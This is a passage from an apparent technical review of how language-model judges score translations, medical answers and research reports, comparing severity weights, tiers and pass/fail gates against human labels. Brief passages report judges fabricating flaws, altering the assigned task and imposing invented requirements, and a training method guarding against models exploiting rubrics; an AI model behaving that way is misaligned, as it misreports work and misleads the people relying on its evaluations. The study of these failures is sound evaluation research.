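The usual weights count a major error as five minor ones, so six minor errors outweigh a major error that could kill someone. Freitag and colleagues partly guard against this by allowing at most five marked errors per segment (the unit of text that annotators score, here a sentence). Minor errors within one segment can therefore at most tie with a major one, but over a whole document they can still outweigh it.

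*LQM* (2026), a variant of MQM, keeps the penalty for a critical error at 25 and divides the total penalty by the number of words. The large penalty makes it less likely that a translation with a critical error will outscore one with only minor errors, but 26 clumsy phrases would still outweigh one critical error. Only a gate that fails any translation with a critical error would prevent this.

### Error Span Annotation

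*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) replaced the formula with the rater's judgment. The rater marks each error as minor or major, without naming its type, and then sets a score from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. The training examples for raters show how this differs from MQM. In them, the correct translation is "The dog ran outside".

| Translation | Severity | Suggested score | Charge with MQM weights |
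|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog walked outside" | minor | 80 | 1 |
| "The dog stayed inside" | major | 20 | 5 |
| "The walked outside" | major | 5 | 5 |

Unlike the MQM formula, the rater can treat one major error as worse than another. The rater can also correct for double counting. In one German translation, a wrong verb affected two separate words, so the rater marked it twice. MQM would deduct points for both marks, but the rater gave the sentence a respectable 70.

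Because each rater supplied both marks and a score, Kocmi and colleagues could test which weights best reproduce the scores. The best fit was 1 for a minor error and 4.8 for a major one, close to the ratio that Freitag and colleagues had chosen for a different purpose. The raters' scores still contained information that the marks lacked, since they agreed more closely with the official MQM annotations for the same translations. Kendall's tau was 0.227 in one run and 0.250 in another for the scores, compared with 0.170 and 0.236 for a formula applied to the same raters' marks. The experiment covered only translation from English to German.

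It also showed how differently people apply the same scheme. The official WMT annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, while a second group of experienced MQM annotators marked 0.53 on the same material. A third of the errors were major in both groups, but the groups disagreed about how much was worth marking.

### Agreement on major and minor errors

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, an Apple study from October, compared four models with human annotators on three sets of translations:

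- WMT23 covers English to German and Chinese to English. Three people independently annotated each segment with MQM.
- Apple's own set contains passages from web pages in 70 language pairs, with two MQM annotations per segment.
- WMT25 covers 14 language pairs and uses Error Span Annotation.

The segments are mostly several sentences long. The models received nearly the same guidelines as the annotators, with no worked examples, and the three open models ran with little or no reasoning. A model's mark counted as a match if it overlapped a human mark by at least one character and had the same severity. The table gives the resulting F1 scores:

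| Test set and severity | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23, major | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| WMT23, minor | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| WMT25, major | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| WMT25, minor | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Web pages, major | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Web pages, minor | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

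On WMT23, three of the four models matched people on major errors almost as well as people matched one another. On minor errors, those models' agreement with people was between a third and a half of the agreement among people. Minor errors were more common than major ones, and common labels are easier to match by chance, so rarity can't explain the lower agreement.

Human annotators also agreed less on minor errors than on major ones in WMT23 and WMT25, so part of the models' difficulty comes from inconsistent labels. Two annotators may both be following the guidelines when one marks a slightly stiff phrase and the other ignores it. On WMT25, the models fell short of human agreement by about as much on major errors as on minor ones.

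On the web pages, by contrast, people agreed more on minor errors than on major ones. Their agreement on overall scores was particularly low for language pairs without English, and Almaghout and colleagues suggest that some annotators for those pairs may have lacked expertise or training. On both MQM sets, the models came closer to the human level of agreement on major errors than on minor ones. Counting errors per segment instead of matching their positions gave a similar result. On the web pages, most models agreed with people about the number of major errors at least as well as people agreed with each other, but they did worse on the number of minor errors.

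These levels of agreement are all low. For nearly all language pairs, Krippendorff's alpha for the overall scores was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. On WMT23, the F1 score for recognizing an error-free segment was 0.10 between people and at most 0.15 for a model. A rule that passes only error-free translations would therefore pass very different translations depending on who marked the errors.

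The models in the study also missed a critical failure. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The guidelines told both annotators and models to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety, which makes this rule a gate. The annotators applied it consistently, with an alpha above 0.90, but the models gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate. Evidently, a judge can agree better with humans on major errors on average and still fail to enforce a gate, even one stated in its prompt.

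Programs trained on human labels also respond weakly to minor errors. *Penalizing Length* (2025) tested MetricX-24, a scoring program whose scores drift as a passage gets longer, even when the added text has no errors. A major error inserted at the start of the passage outweighed much of this drift, but a minor error had little effect on the drift.

### Minor errors that a human reader called valid

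The Apple figures combine cases where a model missed a minor error that a person marked with cases where it marked one that the person did not. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) gives enough detail to separate the two. It studies English translations of Buddhist scriptures from Pali, a classical Indian language. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled a translation as valid, as having a minor error worth correcting, or as having a major error that materially misled the reader, and the majority verdict became the panel's label. The judges could consult a published English translation, but their instructions allowed for legitimate differences from it.

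Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations independently. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| Panel's label | Metzger: valid | Metzger: minor | Metzger: major | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 208 | 4 | 1 | 213 |
| Minor | 96 | 69 | 5 | 170 |
| Major | 6 | 26 | 85 | 117 |
| Total | 310 | 99 | 91 | 500 |

The panel found 85 of the 91 major errors (93.4%). It labeled 170 translations as minor errors, compared with Metzger's 99, and Metzger considered more than half of those 170 valid. Of the 117 translations the panel labeled as major errors, only 6 were valid. The panel rarely missed a minor error, so its disagreement with Metzger came almost entirely from labeling too many translations as minor errors.

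Some of those 96 labels are probably nitpicks, and others may reflect invented requirements, such as following the wording of the published translation. But the only human labels come from the study's author, and the line between a valid variation and a minor error is partly a matter of taste, so another Pali scholar might have agreed with the panel more often. The sample also exaggerates the problem. Metzger chose 100 of the 500 translations because the panel had found an error in them but a separate scoring method had not ranked them among the riskiest fifth. Such a group is likely to contain many false alarms.

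That scoring method used the same three models, which rated each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing the published one. Metzger's figures imply that a translation with a minor error got a worse average score than a valid translation about 90% of the time. The models could evidently detect small flaws fairly well, so the panel's main fault may have been a low threshold for calling something an error. The 90% figure may be too high as well, because Metzger partly used the scores to choose the sample.

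### Whether models rank errors as people do

A judge might find the same errors as a person and still misjudge which are worse. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, tested this with Chinese descriptions of photographs instead of translations. Each description had one planted error, in a person's age or gender or in the type or color of their clothing. Twenty-five students and four models rated the descriptions from 0 to 100. In one condition, they compared each description with a correct one and saw no photograph. The table shows how much higher or lower each error scored than an error about age:

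| Rater | Gender | Color | Clothing type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | −25.3 | −12.5 | +8.4 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | −22.1 | −4.2 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −15.6 | +1.0 | +8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −13.3 | +4.4 | +10.8 |
| GPT-4o | −7.9 | +1.3 | +9.0 |

Only Doubao ranked the four errors in the same order as the students, but its gap between color and age was not statistically significant. The other three models treated a wrong color as no worse than a wrong age. Sun and colleagues suggest that models have learned social norms about gender but lack human color perception, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

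DeepSeek-V3 had the highest linear correlation with the students' scores in this condition (0.78, against 0.74 for Doubao), even though it ranked color errors wrongly. A good overall correlation can hide a consistent mistake about one type of error. However, the students' order is not a fixed standard, because an earlier experiment on similar errors found color to be the worst and age the mildest. The main part of the 2025 experiment also used only eight photographs, and its models are now old.

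Defining severity tiers in the prompt did not consistently improve models' agreement with human scores in one study of machine translation. In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024) compared two prompts for scoring English translations of emotional Chinese social-media posts. One simply asked for a score, and the other defined minor, major and critical errors and gave their weights as 1, 5 and 10. Across five models, each tested with and without worked examples, adding the definitions raised the rank correlation with human scores in four of the ten comparisons and lowered it in six. These models were much weaker than current ones, but the result gives no reason to expect that definitions alone will correct how a model weighs minor and major errors.

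### Discarding errors that are not worth correcting

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, tried to remove unimportant errors by checking whether fixing them helps. One model performs all three steps:

1. It marks the errors in a translation, with their types and severities.
2. For each error, it writes a new version of the translation that corrects that error.
3. It compares each new version with the original, in both orders to reduce any preference for the first or last option. If the correction doesn't improve the translation, the error no longer counts.

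The Fix-guided Verification Filter for code uses the same idea, but it can run the two programs, whereas here the model must judge its own repair. Lu, Ding and colleagues tested eight open models on WMT22. The share of translation pairs that a model ranked in the same order as the human scores, counting ties, rose by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Discarding errors at random lowered that share, so the gain did not come just from counting fewer errors.

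They report that the discarded errors were mainly minor. That is true of some models, but others lost a large share of their major errors as well. The table gives the average number of errors per segment before and after filtering:

| Annotator | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.72 → 1.27 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 0.81 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.26 |
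| Tower 7B | 0.34 → 0.15 | 0.81 → 0.33 |
| People | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The filter discarded at least half of the major errors flagged by two small models, Llama 3 8B and Tower 7B. Some of those errors were probably imaginary. Others may have been real errors that the model couldn't fix, in which case the filter removed the errors a judge most needs to catch.

"Awkward" phrasing also made up 27% of the errors the models marked, but only 12% of those marked by human annotators, who most often marked mistranslations. The share varied from 6% for Llama 3 8B to 52% for Tower 13B, so this is a tendency of particular models more than of judges in general. Awkward style was also common among the errors that filtering discarded, but filtering barely changed the overall mix of error types.

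In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini check fluency, accuracy and consistency in separate calls and rate each error from 1 (mildest) to 4. In languages with many word endings, the consistency check flagged recurring terms because their endings changed with case, gender or number. These changes are grammatically mandatory, so the model was enforcing an invented requirement. Most of these false alarms were rated 1, and Kim and colleagues discarded all consistency errors at that level but kept fluency and accuracy errors rated 1.

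In pilot runs, the model also penalized translations for how they handled "um" and "uh" in transcribed speech. Kim and colleagues told it to ignore fillers and hesitations, a narrower change than dropping a severity level. WMT had not released its human labels when they wrote the paper, so they could not measure whether either change brought the model's scores closer to human scores.

### Scoring without minor errors

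If judges are least reliable on minor errors, leaving those errors out of the score might bring it closer to human judgment. The most direct test would be to delete a model's minor errors and remeasure its agreement with human scores. None of these studies does that, but the Pali labels allow a similar calculation. If any error counts as a failure, the panel's balanced accuracy against Metzger is 82%. If only major errors count, it rises to 93%, and the number of valid translations that the panel rejects falls from 102 to 6. The gain is large, but it comes from asking an easier question on a sample that overrepresents disputed minor errors.

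Human scores partly reflect minor errors. In the Error Span Annotation data, the rater's score had a correlation of −0.52 with the number of major errors and −0.20 with the number of minor errors. If the two counts were uncorrelated, the best combination of them would have a correlation with the score of √(0.52² + 0.20²), or about 0.56, in magnitude. Dropping minor errors would then reduce the correlation by only about 0.04. A judge marks minor errors less accurately than the rater does, so dropping the judge's minor errors might reduce the match with human scores even less, or improve it.

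Counting only major errors barely changes the ranking of whole systems. Freitag and colleagues report separate penalties for major and minor errors for ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs, including some by human translators. Ranking by major errors alone swaps only two neighboring sets in each language pair. Ranking by minor errors alone matches the overall ranking much less closely. For Chinese to English, it puts one of the two human translations last, although that translation came second overall.

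Almaghout and colleagues argue for counting minor errors because, as translation systems improve, major errors become rare and minor ones increasingly separate the best systems. The 2020 data show early signs of this. The two best translations into German, both by people, had average penalties of 0.75 and 0.91 per segment, and minor errors accounted for 0.10 of the 0.16 difference. Between two of the machine systems, OPPO and Huoshan, minor errors accounted for only 0.04 of a 0.20 difference. A score based only on major errors would also give the same perfect mark to every translation without one, even the clumsy ones.

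The weights can matter more when people are compared with machines, because the two tend to make different errors. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) cites a comparison in which a human interpreter made 49 errors and an AI system made 28, although their rates of major errors were similar. Most of the interpreter's errors were omissions, which interpreters often make deliberately to keep up with the speaker.

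In Ding's own study, two expert raters assessed five commercial systems and 26 human interpreters working from English into Chinese. Performances with similar overall scores often contained different kinds of error. The interpreters more often left out or restructured material while keeping the speaker's overall message, whereas even the best systems were more likely to distort the meaning.

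## HealthBench and research reports: agreement on important and optional criteria

On translations, judges came closer to human levels of agreement on major errors than on minor ones. If judges are also more reliable on a rubric's most important criteria, most of their mistakes will be on low-weight criteria and will barely change the score. Experts have written weighted rubrics for medical answers and research reports, which allow a partial check of this idea.

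### Points and penalties in HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic conversations about health, in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. Both examples come from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used HealthBench to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results.

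An answer meets a negative criterion when it contains the harmful content. As in ResearchRubrics, the score is the total points for the criteria met divided by the sum of all positive points.

A penalty lowers an answer's score but, unlike a gate, does not automatically fail it. Suppose the rubric for a question about a missed warfarin dose has the 8-point penalty and three positive criteria worth 6, 5 and 5 points. An answer that meets all three but recommends the double dose scores (16 − 8)/16, or 50%. A safe answer that meets only the 6-point criterion scores 6/16, or 38%, so the dangerous answer ranks higher, as in the satay chicken example.

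Agnoli and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting harmful content separately from the average score, which would not reveal it. The AI Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Overviews contained such a claim.

The Chinese benchmark ClinConsensus has 30 equally weighted criteria for each case, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights miss differences in clinical severity. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that these answers met only 34% of the criteria. The score may be low partly because the developers had removed cases that were easy for language models. Still, many of the criteria evidently describe things that a competent doctor might leave out.

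Zheng and colleagues therefore set a threshold at ten criteria, the average number that the physicians' answers met. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria gets zero, and the tenth and each later criterion add 1/21 of full marks. But any ten criteria are enough, so an answer can reach the threshold without including the most important warning.

### What the comparison with physicians covers

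HealthBench's standard judge is GPT-4.1. To check its verdicts, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and one criterion.

GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707, slightly above the 0.681 they report between physicians. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

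However, the comparison covers only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which describe important behaviors that apply to many conversations, such as telling the user to seek emergency care when necessary. Physicians wrote most of the other criteria for one specific conversation each. These made up 35,028 (85%) of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used, and the official comparison includes no physician verdicts on them.

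The comparison therefore can't show whether GPT-4.1 is more reliable on important criteria than on minor ones. It also leaves many important criteria untested, such as the conversation-specific penalties behind the 22.2% figure for harmful content. GPT-4.1 may judge these penalties more accurately than the consensus criteria, since a specific claim about a drug dose is often easier to recognize than a general behavior such as expressing the right amount of uncertainty. Testing this would require physicians' verdicts on the penalties.

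### Disagreement among physicians

Physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the cases. If two physicians each marked a random 77% of criteria as met, they would disagree about 35% of the time. The actual rate therefore gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

This disagreement limits how well any judge can score. About 94% of the cases have verdicts from exactly two physicians, and when the two disagree, the judge must contradict one of them. A judge that matched every unanimous pair could therefore agree with at most about 89% of the individual verdicts. If it marked criteria as met as often as the physicians did, its macro F1 could reach about 0.86.

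Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's 0.709 mostly reflects disagreement among physicians rather than a weakness of the model. By this calculation, disagreement accounts for only about half the gap to a perfect score. The practical limit is probably lower than 0.86, though, because two physicians will sometimes agree by chance on a borderline case that a third would judge differently.

Borgohain and Mariathas also examined where the variation in verdicts comes from:

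| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which criterion the physician was judging | 15.8% |
| Which physician was judging | 2.4% |
| Everything else, including the particular answer and chance | 81.8% |

The disagreement does not come mainly from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Removing the votes of the seven with the most unusual pass rates changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

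The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Each criterion would have a single severity tier, so sorting these 34 criteria into tiers could not explain any more of the disagreement. Physicians do not necessarily agree more on important criteria. They disagreed on 25.8% of the cases about emergency referrals, where a mistake could be especially dangerous, and on 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty.

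Missing information in the conversation predicted disagreement better. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the uncertainty came from medicine itself. Benchmark writers could therefore reduce some disagreement by including details such as a patient's age or symptoms. The effect would be modest, since these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

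No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot show how often physicians would have disagreed with themselves.

### Fabricated flaws and altered tasks

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 healthcare studies, warns that judges may misdescribe an answer, fabricate flaws in it or even change the task. In its example, a judge based on GPT-4o was supposed to assess how items had been matched in a benchmark for designing clinical trials, but it altered the matching problem instead.

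A fabricated flaw is a false claim about the answer, as were many of the objections judges raised to correct programs. An altered task is more like a phantom criterion. Li and colleagues do not estimate how common either fault is, and their example of an altered task comes from a 2024 study of a prototype.

Across 13 studies, the median rate of agreement with experts was 83%, ranging from 66% to 96%. These rates depend heavily on what counts as agreement. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%. When experts disagree about a yes-or-no question, either verdict will match at least one of them, so the first measure counts every such case as agreement.

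### Two judges on core, supporting and optional criteria

ResearcherBench has 65 questions about AI research and 931 criteria written by experienced researchers. The criteria have a weight of 1 for optional details, 2 for supporting points and 3 for core findings. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge reports by research agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI, then compared the two judges' verdicts:

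| Tier | Pairs of verdicts | Raw agreement, all agents | Kappa, all agents | Raw agreement, Google's agent | Kappa, Google's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 | 73.0% | 0.417 |
| Supporting | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 | 76.6% | 0.389 |
| Core | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 | 77.2% | 0.314 |

These figures measure agreement between the judges, and the comparison includes no human labels. The judges agreed least on optional criteria. Kappa was slightly lower for core criteria than for supporting ones, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

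Google's agent had the highest average score from both judges. On its reports, kappa fell as the criteria became more important, to 0.314 on core criteria, while raw agreement rose. Kappa can be low when agreement is high, a paradox that arises when chance agreement is also high. The published figures imply that chance agreement on this agent's reports was about 54% for optional criteria and 67% for core ones, probably because a strong agent met most of the core criteria. The kappa for core criteria is also imprecise, because each agent has only 127 core verdicts. Even if these were independent, the margin of error would be about ±0.2.

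Claude was the stricter judge in 452 of the judges' 600 disagreements, marking a criterion as unmet when Gemini marked it as met. As in *ComplexIF*, the figures don't show which judge was right.

The content of a criterion may affect agreement between judges as much as its weight does. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, such as an assessment of a method's limitations, and on 21.1% of verdicts about explanations. This gap is about as large as the one between optional and core criteria. The comparison is rough because Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keywords and allowed the categories to overlap.

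### Mandatory criteria in ResearchRubrics

ResearchRubrics, a benchmark from Sharma and colleagues, has 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, and it includes human labels. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, and a report that fails one is fundamentally flawed. Criteria weighted −4 or −5 describe errors serious enough to make a report harmful or invalidate its reasoning. Criteria weighted from −3 to 3 are optional.

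Nine annotators judged 303 reports from three research agents, and Sharma and colleagues compared the annotators' verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that mandatory criteria had "a lower proportion of mismatches" between model judges and people. This is the most direct evidence here that model judges match people better on important criteria, but it is hard to interpret.

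Sharma and colleagues do not say whether they allowed for the number of criteria in each group. If 30% of the criteria were mandatory and the judges were equally reliable on both groups, mandatory criteria would produce only 30% of the mismatches. To compare reliability, one needs the share of criteria in each group that the judges got wrong.

The prompt also includes each criterion's weight, unlike the prompt in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. A judge might read the report more carefully, or apply a stricter standard, when the weight shows that a criterion is mandatory. If agreement really is higher on mandatory criteria, this could be part of the reason.

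Other parts of the prompt may encourage judges to invent requirements. A criterion counts as satisfied only if every required element is "present, well-developed, and appropriately detailed". If a criterion requires only the name of a relevant law, a judge could therefore fail a report that names it correctly because the discussion seems too brief. The answer format also has a field for missing elements that would improve satisfaction. A judge might fill it with things the criterion doesn't require, although the verdict comes first in the format.

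### Two verdicts instead of three

The judges' macro F1 against the annotators was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three verdicts, including "partially satisfied", and between 0.72 and 0.76 with only two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

But the judges did not grade the reports again with a simpler question. For the two-verdict version, Sharma and colleagues counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This raises agreement mechanically, because a disagreement between those two verdicts disappears. Suppose a person and a judge assess the same 100 criteria:

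| | Judge: met | Judge: partly met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: met | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Person: partly met | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Person: not met | 3 | 8 | 14 |

The person and the judge give the same verdict on 61 criteria. If "partly met" counts as "not met", the 16 disagreements between those two verdicts become agreements, for a total of 77. Macro F1 rises from 0.56 to 0.77, about as much as in ResearchRubrics, although the original verdicts are unchanged.

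Having fewer possible verdicts also raises the score from random guessing, from a macro F1 of 0.33 with three verdicts to 0.50 with two if all verdicts are equally common. A fairer test of yes-or-no grading would ask both people and judges for only two verdicts from the start.

The agents ranked in the same order with and without partial credit, so the scores give little reason to prefer either version. Google's agent scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%.

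Without partial credit, a report that covers nine of ten required points loses all credit for the criterion, just like a report that covers none. This is reasonable for a criterion such as "contains no peanut", where partial success is still dangerous, but on other criteria a nitpick can count as a complete failure.

### Examples and model-written elaborations

Sharma and colleagues also tested two changes to the criteria themselves. The experts had written short examples into many criteria, usually in brackets. In one test, a language model deleted the examples and left the rest unchanged. In the other, a model rewrote each criterion in greater detail. The table gives the macro F1 against human verdicts, with partial satisfaction counted as not satisfied:

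| Reports from | Examples deleted | Experts' original criteria | Elaborated by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Google | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The examples added between 1.2 and 2.8 points, possibly because they show a judge what kind of content counts. The judge's prompt also states that the lists of examples are not exhaustive. Without that statement, a judge could easily treat every example as required.

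Elaborating the criteria reduced agreement by 19 to 22 points, to only slightly above 0.50, the level random guessing would give if met and unmet criteria were equally common. Sharma and colleagues suggest that rewriting the criteria shifted their meaning and emphasis.

The rewriting prompt makes this likely. It tells the model to keep the original meaning, but to include more facts that a response should cover and to "add any information that may be missing". The target length is about 100 words. A criterion that requires a report to mention a treatment's side effects could become one that also requires it to say how common they are and how long they last. If the annotators judged the reports by the original criteria, a judge that applied the longer version correctly would reject reports that the annotators had accepted.

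The published results do not separate false rejections from false acceptances, so they can't confirm that added requirements caused the drop. However, Han and Kim's editor, which was not allowed to introduce new concepts, caused no comparable drop.

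## Weights, tiers and gates tested against preference labels

A rubric score should at least rank a good answer above a bad one. Preference labels, which record the better of two answers, make it possible to test whether weights help. *Not All Criteria Matter*, a paper from October 2026, gives an example of how equal weights can fail. A user asks for the capital of France. One answer correctly names Paris, while the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. If the rubric gives equal weight to correctness, a heading and a friendly closing, the right answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3.

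Overlapping criteria can have the same effect. In the paper's other example, one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. A less informative answer scores higher because its single recommendation satisfies three criteria that describe much the same thing.

### When a critical criterion always decides

Let W be the weight of the critical criterion and S the sum of all the other weights. An answer that meets the critical criterion scores at least W, and an answer that fails it scores at most S (before dividing by the total). The critical criterion therefore decides every comparison in which only one answer meets it if, and only if:

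W > S

If a rubric has only one critical criterion, that criterion must carry more than half of the total weight. If there are several, each one must outweigh all the non-critical criteria together. MQM's weights for translation errors cannot guarantee this, because the number of minor errors has no fixed limit.

In the recipe example, "contains no peanut" had a weight of 4 and the other criteria added up to 6, so the satay chicken beat the lentil curry. A weight of 7 reverses the order. A gate, which multiplies the whole score by the verdict on the critical criterion, does the same:

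| Rule | Lentil curry | Satay chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut criterion has a weight of 4 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Peanut criterion has a weight of 7 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 6/13 = 0.46 |
| Weight of 4, plus a gate | 0.50 | 0 |

The large weight still leaves the satay chicken with 0.46, which could pass a low threshold or raise a system's average. It also leaves less than half of the scale for everything else. The gate avoids both problems, but it gives every dish with peanuts a zero. This is a drawback in training, where a model learns from differences between scores.

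### What a gate costs when the judge is wrong

Suppose the selective judge from the earlier example, with 10% false rejections and 20% false acceptances, grades 100 recipes. Ten contain peanuts, but all are otherwise perfect, and the judge makes mistakes only on the peanut criterion.

| | 90 safe recipes | 10 recipes with peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score, weight of 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average score from the judge, weight of 4 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
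| Correct score with a gate | 1.00 | 0 |
| Average score from the judge with a gate | 0.90 | 0.20 |

With the gate, a safe recipe that the judge wrongly rejects loses the full point instead of 0.4. The judge gives 17 recipes a zero, and nine of those are safe. But if recipes need a score of 0.6 to pass, the weighted sum lets through all ten dishes with peanuts, while the gate stops eight of them. The gate is worth having if serving one dish with peanuts is worse than losing about 1.1 safe ones.

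The gate is harder to justify when critical failures are rare. If only one recipe in 100 contained peanuts, the gate would on average reject 9.9 safe recipes and stop 0.8 dangerous ones per 100. It would then be worth using only if serving a dangerous dish were more than 12 times as bad as losing a safe one. That is easily true for a severe allergy, but probably not for a wrong filename.

Using several gates makes false rejections more likely, as in the legal benchmark that fails an answer for missing a single criterion. Using a dominant weight instead doesn't avoid the problem when the score is used for ranking, because a safe recipe that the judge wrongly thinks contains peanuts still ranks below every recipe it considers peanut-free.

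A 10% error rate is realistic even for important criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges disagreed on 19.2% of the core criteria for research reports. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no criterion, one of them is wrong, so their error rates averaged at least 9.6%.

### How existing gates work

*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives an answer zero if it fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise the score is:

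score = 0.40 + 0.35 × share of good-to-have criteria met + 0.25 × share of ideal criteria met

Its developers argue that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well the report is written. They tie each mandatory criterion to a specific failure. One task concerns an employee who is building a legal case. The answer must not recommend "360 feedback", in which colleagues review one another, on the grounds that the employee could claim the reviews reflect personal bias. An invented requirement does the most damage when it is also a gate. Another human-resources expert might consider such reviews acceptable with the right safeguards, but the gate would give that expert's answer zero.

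Several training methods limit when a gate applies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the gate sets the reward to zero only if one essential criterion scores below 0.5 or two are partly met. *CARE* (2026) applies its gate only to constraints that it adds to stop a model from exploiting the rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria and gives each group a "failure clause" that names a failure, such as delaying urgent care. A response that commits the failure earns nothing for the whole group. A model can make up for an ordinary deduction by adding more content, but nothing else in the group can restore this credit. The total is still the sum of the group scores, so good results in other groups can compensate for the failure.

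### Essential, important, optional and pitfall

*Rubrics as Rewards* uses severity tiers without a gate. A model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labels each one by tier. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The pitfalls are phrased positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer gains points by meeting them.

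These weights are so close together that failing an essential criterion barely lowers the score. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's blood is dangerously acidic, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that explains the calculation and the need for caution but recommends 400 milliequivalents would score 4.3/5.3, or 81%, if it failed only the essential criterion on the dose. With equal weights it would score 86%.

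The paper compares two ways of combining the criteria. In the first, the judge checks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted sum. In the second, the judge receives all the criteria with their tier labels and gives the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10. The researchers used each method to train Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and the second gave the best results overall. A judge that rates the whole answer can treat a wrong dose as decisive, but readers can't tell from the single rating whether it did.

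The researchers also removed parts of the rubrics and trained the model again. They used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, with tier labels | 37.2% |
| Without tier labels | 38.8% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The model scored slightly higher without the tier labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score, which suggests that the lesser criteria taught the model something useful. But HealthBench gives higher scores to answers that cover many points, so a model trained on fewer criteria is at a disadvantage. A language model also graded the test answers, so these results do not show which answers people would prefer.

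The content of the rubrics seems to matter more than the labels. In a similar experiment, giving the model that wrote the rubrics a reference answer raised the trained model's score from 32.0% to 35.9%.

### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

*Not All Criteria Matter* proposes Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), in which a model compares criteria two at a time instead of assigning a weight or tier to each. The comparisons use only the user's request and the rubric, so the same weights apply to every answer to that request.

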